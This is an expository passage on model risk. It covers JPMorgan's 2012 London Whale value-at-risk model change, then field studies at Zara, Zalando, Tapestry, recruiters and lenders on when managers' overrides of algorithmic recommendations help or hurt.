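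The new model took effect for 27 January and cut the figure by even more. For the same positions, that day's value at risk was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

Hagan had never designed a value-at-risk model before. He had built this one in about two months at the request of Martin-Artajo, whose traders the limit restrained. He had described the method behind it as conservative and likely to give higher figures. When investigators told him how far the figure had fallen, he mouthed "wow". He said he had never fully understood the old model and so did not know exactly why his own gave lower results.

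The bank's model reviewers knew that Hagan entered data into spreadsheets by hand, and they described the process as "error prone". They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the data entry, but they set no deadline and did not follow up, and the office never automated it. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time the reviewers did not compare the two models' results and required only limited testing against past data. The spreadsheets contained errors that nobody found until April or May, and the bank later concluded that one of them had probably halved the model's estimate of how much prices move.

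The bank also considered lowering the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million to match the new model, but did not. The traders could then triple the portfolio without exceeding the limit again. On 6 April the new model gave $68 million, when the old one would have given $192 million. The bank returned to the old model in May. Treasury & Risk's *dimon defends banks disclosures* (2012) reports that Dimon told Congress the new model did not cause the loss but "may have aggravated what happened".

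The office had an argument against the old model. Hagan pointed out that the bank's losses had not exceeded its value at risk on any day in the previous year, when they should have exceeded it on 12 or 13. This calibration test indicated that the old model overstated the risk. But one year of the whole bank's results was weak evidence about a single portfolio that was growing quickly, and it could not show that $66 million was the right figure. The obvious check was to apply the new model to the previous year and count the days on which the portfolio lost more than the model allowed. The reviewers did only a little of this, partly because the office lacked the data.

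The office's staff disputed the Comprehensive Risk Measure figure for weeks but pressed the reviewers to approve the lower value-at-risk figure, a difference in treatment that is hard to defend. The Comprehensive Risk Measure doubled in five weeks while the traders were adding billions in new positions, and the head of the model group explained the increase in writing. Nobody explained why value at risk halved overnight when the positions had not changed.

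### Why the office treated them differently

A general distrust of models cannot be the reason, since the same people attacked one model and hurried another into use.

Some of them seem to have sincerely believed that the portfolio was safer than the bank's models showed. Weiland wrote in February that it was "relatively flat", meaning its opposing positions roughly cancelled out. In a recorded call, Hagan complained about "creating risks when there were no risks". Their confidence rested on experience with a much smaller portfolio. By April the traders had an $82 billion position in a single index, equal to 10 to 15 days of the market's total trading in it. They could not sell quickly without driving the price down, a problem they had not faced when the whole portfolio was worth $4 billion.

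Some of the office's own experience was a reason to take the bank's model more seriously. Bruno Iksil, the trader who managed the portfolio, wrote in his notes that by 24 January it had begun to "lose money in an uncontrollable way". On 30 January he warned Martin-Artajo that more losses were coming. The purchasing director's private information, by contrast, was a reason to doubt her model.

The office also had strong incentives to prefer low figures. JPMorgan had told it to reduce its risk-weighted assets before new capital rules arrived. In December 2011 Martin-Artajo sent Drew a plan to cut them by $13 billion, with $7 billion coming from changes to models and $2 billion from trading out of positions. In January Iksil estimated that shrinking the portfolio would cost $590 million if the bank kept its standard model, but perhaps as little as $100 million if it accepted the office's own.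 The head of the London office wrote "We need to win on the methodology" on 1 March, the day before Weiland received the $6.3 billion figure.

This looks like motivated rejection, which means rejecting a result because accepting it would have unwelcome consequences. It isn't necessarily dishonest, since people who stand to save hundreds of millions of dollars if a model overstates risk can easily come to believe that it does. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations acknowledges that staff who thought the models overstated risk could want figures that were both lower and more accurate.

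A better reason for their doubt was that the measure was new. The bank was still adjusting its model for the Comprehensive Risk Measure, and the calculations had only just resumed after a five-week breakdown. In the transcript of the Senate hearing, also titled *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), Weiland calls "garbage" an inappropriate word and describes it as a first reaction to a figure from a model still in development. That fairly explains his suspicion, but the new value-at-risk model was even newer, and they did not distrust it for being new.

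The risk staff were also in a weak position. The investment office had no chief risk officer until January 2012, and the man who took the job had not worked in risk management at the bank before. Weiland had originally reported to Drew, who was also in charge of the traders. The bank changed his reporting line after regulators objected, but he told investigators that this had made no real difference. The office's risk committee met three times in 2011 and not again until 28 March 2012. When a risk officer in London helped draft a request for a higher limit on another measure, he sent the draft to Iksil and asked whether he agreed with it.

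Investigators reported that Weiland said it was not his job to enforce the risk limits. He disputed this at the hearing and said enforcing them was part of his job, in partnership with senior management. On either account, the office lacked what bank supervisors call "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the standing to get something changed.

These causes probably mattered at different points. Novelty can explain the first doubts about the $6.3 billion estimate, but only the incentives, perhaps along with sincere belief, explain why the office scrutinised one model so much harder than the other. The weakness of the risk staff helps explain why neither mistake met much resistance inside the office.

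### Whether the model was right

After the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, wrote to regulators in a letter from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. He presented the Comprehensive Risk Measure as the best example of a model that had accurately predicted a loss in dollars. At the hearing, he had asked Weiland whether it was a coincidence that the model's estimate of $6.3 billion was so close to the actual loss of $6.2 billion. Weiland found it "hard to believe that it was complete coincidence", but said he did not know which scenarios had produced the estimate.

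The model's $6.3 billion figure was a level that losses should exceed in only 1 year in 100 (99% confidence), not a forecast of the year's loss. The closeness of the two numbers is therefore weaker evidence for the model than it looks. If the model was right, a loss about that large was very unlikely in any given year, so its occurrence within months is slight evidence that the figure was too low.

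The model and the loss also concerned different portfolios. The $6.3 billion figure was based on the positions of 22 February, before the huge purchases of late March, and covered only one of the portfolio's two books. The measure assumes markets under great stress, but the bank lost its money in what Levin's letter itself calls "a relatively benign credit environment". Venkatakrishnan's email discussed the increase as an addition to risk-weighted assets and a reasonable capital charge, not as a predicted loss.

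The investment office was still wrong to dismiss the figure, given what its managers could have known in March. The measure had tripled in seven weeks, and Venkatakrishnan had given them a specific reason that they could check against the trading records. Other measures also indicated growing risk. One estimated the loss if credit premiums rose by a hundredth of a percentage point. The portfolio exceeded the $5 million limit on that estimate on 6 January, and by 9 February the estimate had reached $18.7 million. The portfolio's total number of limit breaches rose from 6 in the last quarter of 2011 to more than 170 in the next quarter.

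A single position can break several limits, and a breach that continues gets counted again, so those breaches were not 170 independent warnings. Weiland also reasonably objected that the premium measure added up the positions without allowing for how they move together. But he responded by proposing to replace the limit, and the breach continued until May. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the measure had been "a sign of something that we did not see at the time".

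A sceptical manager could have asked which scenarios produced the $6.3 billion, settled the dispute over the $33 billion, and run the model again without the new positions. Drew could have stopped new purchases until she had answers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concludes that heeding the measure in early March would have prevented the disastrous trades later that month. The dates support this, but it's unclear how much of the $6.2 billion loss the bank would have avoided, because the portfolio was already very large and would have been expensive to sell.

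### Equal scrutiny

A practical rule for risk teams from this case is to examine a welcome result as hard as an unwelcome one. They can start a review whenever a figure moves by more than a set amount in either direction, and first check whether the underlying positions changed enough to explain it. Both of JPMorgan's figures would have triggered such a review. Changes in the positions explained the movement in the Comprehensive Risk Measure but not the movement in value-at-risk under the new model.

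It also helps to write down the tests before anyone sees the result. People who already know which answer they want can always find another objection to a model they dislike, or excuse a missing test in one they like. Hagan doubted that the bank's model was valid for extreme risks while typing data for his own model into spreadsheets at night. If the office had committed in December to several months of parallel running, a proper test against past losses and automated data entry, his model could not have gone into use in January.

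The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommends a more one-sided rule, under which regulators would view any model that sharply lowers measured risk with "extreme skepticism". This makes sense for an outside regulator, because a bank's incentives mostly favour low figures. Inside a company, an exaggerated risk figure also does damage. The London traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio to meet the bank's target would cost $400 million to $516 million, a large expense if a faulty model prompted the sale. A lower figure can also be correct. In September 2012 the bank introduced another value-at-risk model, which cut its overall figure by about 20%. The subcommittee's report treats this as part of a pattern, but Levin's letter says that investigators did not examine the bank's internal documents to find out why it changed the model.

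JPMorgan's reforms relied heavily on more limits and faster reporting. The bank gave the investment office 260 limits and required staff to report serious breaches to the chief executive, including any that lasted three days. The subcommittee's investigators doubted this would be enough, because Dimon had already heard about the breach in January and had responded by approving a higher limit.

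## Company field studies of what managers' overrides are worth

JPMorgan's investment office dismissed one estimate, but a single case can't show how often managers are right to overrule a model. Retailers, recruiters and lenders record the results of thousands of smaller decisions in which someone can accept or override a model's recommendation. Researchers have used these records, and experiments inside the companies, to estimate how much the overrides gain or lose.

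### Zara's markdown recommendations

The Spanish fashion chain Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country, supported by a small committee, decides every week how far to cut prices. Products that cost the same before the sale, such as all basic tops at €19.95, form a price category and share one price throughout. Prices can only fall, and once two categories reach the same price, they must have the same price for the rest of the sale.

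Managers used to follow a rule of thumb: if a category's stock was going to outlast the sale, they cut its price. A weekly report showed them how long the remaining stock in each category would last at the current rate of sale. With 600 tops left and 100 selling each week, for example, the stock would last six weeks. Managers also cut prices to merge two categories, which left them with fewer prices to set. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

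Zara then adopted software that forecasts demand and calculates which prices should bring in the most revenue over the rest of the sale, which may mean holding a price and leaving some stock unsold. In a controlled experiment in all of Zara's Belgian and Irish stores in 2008, the new process raised clearance revenue by 5.8% (Caro and Gallien, 2011, *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*).

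Zara introduced the tool in other countries but let country managers set the final prices. Their pay depended on revenue, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined the managers' decisions in the winter sale of 2010. Managers accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices in the 34 countries where Zara owned its stores, compared with 46.4% in the 22 countries where franchisees ran them. These figures may overstate the tool's influence, since managers may have planned some of the same prices anyway.

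Franchise managers set a lower price than the tool recommended in 38.5% of cases and a higher one in 15.1%. Often the tool recommended no change and the manager cut the price anyway.

The departures fit the old rule of thumb. The chance of a departure rose by about one percentage point for each extra week the stock was expected to last. Managers who departed also tended to merge categories faster than the tool recommended. They seem to have still been trying to clear stock, while the tool calculated prices to maximise revenue. As with the packaging supplier, part of the disagreement arose because managers were solving a different problem from the one the model was built to solve.

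The number of price categories also affected how often managers departed from the tool's recommendations. At the start of the 2010 sale, the 20 product groups in the study contained more than 200 price categories. In countries with Zara-owned stores, each additional category within a product group raised the chance of a departure by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 39%. In franchise countries it lowered the chance by 1.5 points, though this result is less certain. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers left the harder problems to the tool, while Zara's own managers, who worked together at headquarters, may have felt a need to prove themselves, but they could not test this. An overloaded manager is probably not weighing each recommendation on its merits, whether she falls back on an old habit or accepts whatever the tool produces.

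Zara changed the tool's screen twice to draw attention to revenue. In summer 2011 it began to display the figure that the tool maximises, clearance revenue as a percentage of the initial stock's full-price value. A manager who had taken €450,000 from stock worth €1 million at full price would see 45. The change had no detectable effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. In summer 2012 Zara added each manager's own figure for the same week and product group a year earlier. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the change in countries with Zara-owned stores.

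Managers may have found a number hard to interpret until they had something to compare it with. Zara changed the screen everywhere at once, so the estimate holds only if the two kinds of country would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the tool least and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Chance explains some of this pattern, because unusually low or high figures tend to move back towards the average, but it can't explain the overall rise.

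The new display made the company's goal clearer but gave managers no direct evidence of how accurate the tool's forecasts were. It therefore increased their reliance on the tool without necessarily making their trust in it more justified.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

According to IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), Zara managers who departed from the tool's recommendations more often earned less revenue. Their overrides may have lowered revenue, or managers with unpopular stock may have both cut prices more and earned less.

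The value of an override is the difference between what happened and what would have happened to the same product at the model's price. Nobody can observe both. Suppose a manager cuts the price of 100 slow-selling coats, which then earn €8 of profit each. She leaves 900 other coats at the model's price, and these earn €12 each. Her overrides seem to have cost €4 per coat. But if the slow sellers would have earned only €6 at the model's price, she gained €2 on each:

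apparent effect (8 − 12 = −4) = value of the override (8 − 6 = +2) + difference that existed anyway (6 − 12 = −6)

The error can also make a manager look better than she is, as when she mostly overrides the model on products that are about to become fashionable.

Statisticians can adjust for differences that appear in the data, such as past sales, but they can't adjust in the same way for managers' private information, because the data don't contain it. Yet that information is the main reason to let managers override a model.

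Random assignment solves this problem. The manager proposes her price cuts as usual, and the company blocks a random half of them. The blocked coats reveal the missing €6. On average, the blocked and allowed coats are alike, even in what the manager privately knew about them, so the difference in their profits measures what her overrides were worth. She must not know which proposals the company will block, or she may propose different ones.

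### Blocking discounts at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments of this kind at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Three of the four researchers worked there.

Zalando's software forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 discount levels. It then sets a separate discount for each country, between 0% and 70%, to maximise expected profit while meeting a revenue target. Safety limits prevent sudden large changes. Category managers, who specialise in a type of product such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then propose a lower price, using the same discount for every country. Their discounts covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

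To limit the commercial risk, the researchers began with the discounts that looked least promising. They ranked all proposals by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's, and used only the lower half. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando blocked the managers' discounts on a random subset of these products without the category managers' knowledge.

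The researchers assigned products to groups in clusters of similar items rather than individually. If two similar jackets were in different groups, a shopper might buy the discounted one instead of the full-price one, and the comparison would then count that switch as an effect of the discount.

A larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked all the managers' discounts in the treated group, regardless of rank. The table shows how blocking changed results for products that managers had discounted.

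| Discounts that Zalando blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller experiment: lower-ranked half only | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Larger experiment: all discounts | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Larger experiment: effect in the lower-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Larger experiment: effect in the higher-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

Zalando would therefore not clearly have gained from abolishing overrides. Blocking the higher-ranked discounts cost about a third of the profit on those products. The lower-ranked discounts did harm in the smaller experiment and probably brought no benefit in the larger one.

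The 237% increase is less dramatic than it looks. With the managers' discounts in place, one half of the products in that experiment made a loss that cancelled out part of the other half's profit, so even a moderate gain is large as a percentage of what remained. The discounts were also deeper, so blocking them raised prices by roughly a third, compared with about 15% in the larger, later experiment.

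Blocking also left much more stock unsold, and a two-week experiment can't show what Zalando eventually earned or lost on that stock. Category managers sometimes discount a product because the company has too much of it. Both experiments may therefore understate what the discounts were worth.

The researchers say some overrides failed because a uniform discount ignores differences between countries. In both experiments, prices varied more between countries once Zalando blocked the managers' discounts, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that uniformity caused the losses. They say other overrides worked because managers can go beyond the algorithm's safety limits when they have good reason to.

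The ranking identified the profitable discounts using the company's own forecasts, which did not include the managers' reasons. If the managers' advantage had come entirely from private information, the forecasts should have been poor at spotting it. Part of the gain may therefore have come from deeper discounts that the safety limits had ruled out. If so, looser limits might capture some of it without any override.

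Huelden and colleagues suggest using the ranking to block weak overrides automatically. This is reasonable at Zalando, where the experiments checked the ranking against actual profits. Without such a check, a company would be using a model to judge objections to the same model. An override based on real private information, like the professor's broken leg, could rank near the bottom because that information isn't in the model's data.

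### Recruiters who overruled a job test

Most companies have never randomised their overrides, so researchers need other ways to judge them. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, although the companies had paid for weeks of training.

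The companies introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whom they preferred. Even so, once a location adopted the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They calculated the exception rate by dividing the number of exceptions by the largest number possible in that group of applicants. Suppose two green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. That makes one exception, because one yellow was hired while one green was not. Hiring both yellows would have made four, two for each yellow, so the exception rate is 25%. The average in the data was 22%.

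Recruiters who made more exceptions hired worse workers. Among recruiters at the same location, an exception rate about 10 percentage points higher was associated with job tenures 6% to 7% shorter. If recruiters had made exceptions only when an interview told them something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

This is weaker evidence than a random block, because recruiters who make many exceptions may face different applicants. The data also leave out job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, the yellow applicant who got it would wrongly count as an exception. Hoffman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and found a similar result.

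They also looked at people whom a recruiter passed over one month but who started work later. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant hired instead, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, a difference too small to be sure of. Faster work did not seem to make up for the shorter stays. In the six companies with data on output per hour, recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers.

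The study measures only the average result of the exceptions, and some of them were surely good. The job was also simple and repetitive, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's impressions may be worth more when the work is complex. The recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their own mistakes. They lacked the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

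### Car parts and trade credit

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

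A plausible reason is that a model can learn most of what matters from a mature part's long sales history. A newer part has a short history, and past sales are a poor guide when demand is rising, so a merchant who talks to garages may know things that are not in the data.

The closest of these studies to a risk team's work concerns trade credit, where suppliers deliver goods and let customers pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 trade-credit lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers. The lenders subscribed to Credit2B, a company that predicts whether each customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

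At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders received an on-screen slider. Credit2B told them to use it to raise or lower a recommended limit if they had private information about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation. Over the next three months, the gap between recommended and actual lending grew by 18% more among lenders with the slider.

Lenders with the slider got better results overall, measured by their customers' later payments and credit scores. The improvement in credit risk came only from very opaque borrowers, meaning private firms with no public financial statements or social media accounts. Lenders with and without the slider did equally well with public companies and with private firms that were on social media.

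The slider worsened credit risk among borrowers that several lenders were competing to supply. But lenders with the slider later saw more growth in sales orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The model predicted only late payment. A sales director and a credit manager could disagree about whether these overrides were mistakes.

Sutherland (2021) points out in *Technology is changing lending* that all lenders in the experiment could depart from the model's recommended limit, with or without the slider. Those with the slider had an easier way to do so, and they also got an email, an online training session and a banner inviting them to use it. The results therefore show the effect of encouraging overrides, which may differ from the effect of allowing them for the first time.

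### When overrides added value

Overrides tended to help when the model had little relevant data and the manager had a way of knowing more, as with opaque borrowers and growing car-part lines. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) found a similar pattern in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*. They built a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians, and showed salespeople their own model's recommended prices. Profit on the affected quotes rose by 11%. In simulations, however, the salespeople earned more than their models on unusual or complex quotes.

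A field study of a large retailer, summarised in *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, found that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding them when past data were limited or uncertainty was high. In laboratory studies, people were wrong to abandon algorithms as tasks became less predictable, but those algorithms always followed the best possible strategy. A retailer's forecasting model isn't guaranteed to do that, and the retailer's managers may know something about next month that the sales history doesn't show. Uncertainty by itself is a poor reason to overrule a model, because it makes the manager's forecast worse too.

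Studies of lending better illustrate what useful private information looks like. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender where loan officers make the final decision after receiving an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more "soft" information, facts that are hard to put into a database. Slides from a 2026 conference *Discussion* of the paper list examples from the officers' written comments, including family support, referrals, business prospects and explanations for a lawsuit or a cash-flow problem.

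Some reasons for overriding a score are much easier to check than others. A credit manager can compare an explanation for a lawsuit with the court papers. An opinion about business prospects is harder to verify, and may only repeat what the score already reflects.

Information that only managers had can also become available to models. Costello and colleagues found that the slider brought no benefit for small private firms with social media accounts, although earlier research had assumed that personal relationships help lenders to judge such firms in general. The researchers infer that modern models can use sources that earlier ones did not. A risk team that once found a type of override useful should therefore test it again after the model gets new data.

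Overrides were worth less when managers had a reason other than accuracy to depart from the model. In the retailer study, pressure from stakeholders and badly aligned incentives made overrides harmful. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less profit when their interests differed from the lender's. JPMorgan's investment office had a similar incentive, because lower risk figures would have saved it from expensive sales. Good incentives may not be enough, since Zara's managers had an incentive to raise revenue but many seem to have kept pursuing an older goal.

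How people review a recommendation may matter as well. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, published as *The Power of Disagreement*. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when Lu encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically than when they accepted them automatically. A critical reviewer can still accept most recommendations, so the override rate alone doesn't prove how well or how independently people review them.

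Many of these conditions come from subgroup results, which are less reliable than a study's overall result. The link with scarce data is more convincing than the rest because it appears in several companies and kinds of decision.

### Rare losses

Retailers can measure the value of overrides this way because they make many small decisions and soon see the results. Zalando had sales figures for thousands of products within two weeks. The losses a risk team deals with are often rare, slow to appear and very large.

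Suppose that 2% of customers default when a company uses a model's credit limits, and that managers' adjustments would cut this to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of customers needed in each group is about

7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300.

A company whose managers adjust 200 limits a year would need 23 years to collect both groups, even if those adjustments halved the default rate. The formula also assumes that customers default independently, but in a recession many default together, and a thousand of those defaults may provide little more evidence than a few.

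Researchers can get answers faster by measuring outcomes that are more common than default. Costello and colleagues used payment behaviour and credit scores, which change within months. But managers who are good at predicting which customers will pay late might have no special insight into which will fail in a crisis. Similarly, managers who can predict late deliveries might not be able to predict a supplier's bankruptcy.

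Average profit can also be the wrong way to judge overrides. An unsuccessful discount on one coat costs a few euros, which a successful discount on another makes up for. But if managers raise credit limits for customers who all depend on the same industry, the overrides may look profitable for years and then cause a loss that wipes out the gains. An experiment during a calm period would make these overrides look good, because its results would include the extra sales but not the crisis.

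Random blocking is also unsuitable for some decisions, such as whether to ignore a risk officer's objection to a huge position. A bank could block overrides at random on small, reversible decisions, such as modest changes to credit limits, starting with those where a mistake would cost least, as Zalando did. For larger decisions, it could choose at random which overrides get a second review before they take effect. This would measure the value of the review without making anyone act against an objection they believed to be sound.

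The largest exposures will provide too few cases for any experiment. A risk team can still log each manager's reason for an override before the outcome is known, and examine those reasons. The field studies suggest asking what the manager knows that the model lacks, whether someone else can verify it, and what the manager stands to gain if the model is wrong. At JPMorgan in March 2012, the investment office could not give a good account of what it knew that the model lacked, and it stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars if the model was wrong.

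## Tapestry's stock allocation: an interpretable model against an opaque one

In a field experiment at Tapestry, the New York fashion company that then owned Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman, employees more readily followed an opaque model than one whose steps they could trace. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment. The result challenges the assumption that people reject what they don't understand, which may lead a company whose managers keep overruling a model to show them how it works or switch to a simpler one.

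Tapestry's allocators decide how many units of each product to send to each store. If they send too few, the store runs out while customers still want the product. If they send too many, the stock sits unsold in one store when another could have sold it.

According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, allocators made half of these decisions with recommendations from an interpretable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. Suppose a store sold 4, 6 and then 11 of a certain handbag, and the model gives these weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. The forecast is then

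0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 11 = 8.1 handbags.

For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. Allocators could not retrace how it reached a number. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement, and DeStefano and colleagues describe the two as performing similarly.

When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations and got better results with it. Uncertainty seems to have made the opaque model more acceptable, whereas in the laboratory people had turned away from algorithms as tasks became less predictable. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the interpretable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

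But the two models differed in more than interpretability. The simple model's three-week average didn't account for upcoming holidays, so an allocator who raised an order before one was using information the model lacked. She had less reason to correct the opaque model, which already included holidays. Some overrides of the simple model were therefore probably sensible, even if the harmful ones outweighed them. The allocators also knew that colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model. The experiment is good evidence that people won't necessarily follow a model because it is interpretable, but it can't show that opacity alone made them follow the other one.

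### Overconfident troubleshooting

To find out why the allocators behaved this way, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten allocators, two managers and two of the algorithm's developers. They concluded that allocators engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting", rejecting an interpretable model's recommendation because they overestimated their understanding of the processes behind it.

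In the handbag forecast, for example, an allocator who expected to send five handbags sees a recommendation of eight. She looks for the cause and quickly finds that the latest week's 11 sales contribute 5.5 of the 8.1. She remembers that the weekend was sunny, decides that the weather brought in extra shoppers, and sends five after all. Her explanation may be right, but she looked for it only because she disliked the recommendation, and with only three inputs to check, she could nearly always find a week to blame. If the machine-learning model had recommended eight, she would have had no single number to dispute.

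Brown reports that allocators often made up stories like this to connect a model's inputs to its output, and then overruled the model because of them. The interviews help show how people reasoned, but people describe their own reasoning imperfectly, and interviews with 14 employees of one company can't show how common the habit is elsewhere. The sales results are the best reason to call the troubleshooting overconfident, since well-founded corrections should not have left stores short of stock.

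Troubleshooting is part of a risk team's job, but the allocator should test her explanation. If sunny weekends bring in extra shoppers, other products in the store should also have sold well, and sales should have risen on earlier sunny weekends. She could also write down her own forecast each time she overrules the model, then compare both forecasts with actual sales a few weeks later. After 50 cases, she would know more about how well her troubleshooting works than she could learn from studying the formula carefully.

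### What the approval of colleagues is worth

The second explanation from the interviews is "social proofing". People who are unsure what to do often follow others, assuming that the others know more. Tapestry's allocators could not question the opaque model, but they knew that respected colleagues with the same experience had helped make it. The researchers think that this combination made the difference.

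This might be a sensible way to decide. Few people who use a medicine read the trial reports, and it is reasonable to rely on someone competent who has. Colleagues may also have improved the model, for example by telling its developers about a promotion that distorted past sales. But their involvement could just as easily lead people to accept the model without evidence. If trust is justified only when it would fall if the model got worse, the colleagues must have been able to notice a bad model and willing to report it.

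A little arithmetic makes the difference clear. Suppose an allocator starts out thinking that a new model is equally likely to be good or bad. If her colleagues would approve 90% of good models and 80% of bad ones, their approval should raise her estimate that the model is good only to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

If they would approve 90% of good models but only 10% of bad ones, their approval should raise her estimate to 90%. In both cases she hears that people she respects tested the model and were happy with it.

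The colleagues' approval would count as evidence only if they had run the model on past weeks that its developers had not used to build it, and compared its recommendations with what the stores went on to sell and with the quantities that the allocators and the old method would have produced. They would also need to allow for stockouts. If a store receives five handbags and sells the last one on Tuesday, it records five sales, even if nine customers wanted one. A model that recommends five again would match the sales record exactly, even though five was too few.

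Average performance over all products and stores would not be enough either, because a model could have a good average and still do badly on new products, holiday weeks and small shops, where allocators most want help. Some of the testers should have had no part in building the model, and they would need the power to delay the launch. They would also have to tell the other allocators what they found, including where the model failed. An allocator who hears that the model does badly on new products can be more careful with those and still rely on it for older ones.

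Highly trained staff also accept tools they don't understand. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, which draws on two years of observation in four groups at an investment bank, calls this "black boxing". It can save time, but somebody still has to check the tool. If every employee assumes that a respected colleague has checked it, a bad model could spread through a company without anyone testing it.

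### The same model with and without its formula

To isolate the effect of transparency, researchers have to show people the same model in different ways. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this in four online experiments with 3,800 people in total, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated what flats on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

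Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted price. Some people also saw the formula that produced the price. The formula used either all eight facts or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Both versions gave the same rounded price for every flat in the experiment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

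In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input formula understood the model well enough to be the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than people who saw an eight-input model as a black box, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Its linear formula adds the same amount for each extra bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, although one might expect them to notice it first.

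The researchers suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd flats. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that such a flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected errors better in the third experiment, in which everyone made an estimate before seeing the model. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight.

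Tapestry's allocators changed recommendations that they should have accepted, while participants in the online New York experiments made the opposite mistake and followed predictions that they should have corrected. The allocators had experience and strong expectations, and the participants were members of the public who received a flat $2.50. Despite these differences, seeing a model's workings did not help either group tell its good outputs from its bad ones, which is the main thing a risk team needs managers to do. The online experiments suggest two simple aids: asking managers for their own estimate before they see the model's, and flagging any case that looks unlike those in the model's data.

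There is some evidence that understanding an algorithm helps people use it well. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes a hiring experiment in which 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got a comprehension question about their algorithm wrong. After using these answers to check its results, the paper concludes that understanding an algorithm is vital for a person and an algorithm to do better together than either would alone. However, people who answer such questions correctly may just be paying more attention, and attentive people would probably make better hiring decisions anyway.

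### Showing results instead of workings

A manager can also judge a model by its record. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Their participants, college graduates recruited online, managed an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. In each of 30 rounds, most of them chose an order, saw an AI recommendation, and then kept their order or switched.

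Demand ranged from 450 to 550 loaves in the steady version of the task and from 50 to 950 in the volatile one. If a leftover loaf costs the shop as much as a missed sale, the best order is 500 in both. That order misses demand by an average of 25 loaves a day in the steady version and 225 in the volatile one. Good advice can therefore look wrong nearly every day, just as a sound loss estimate can look wrong in any single year.

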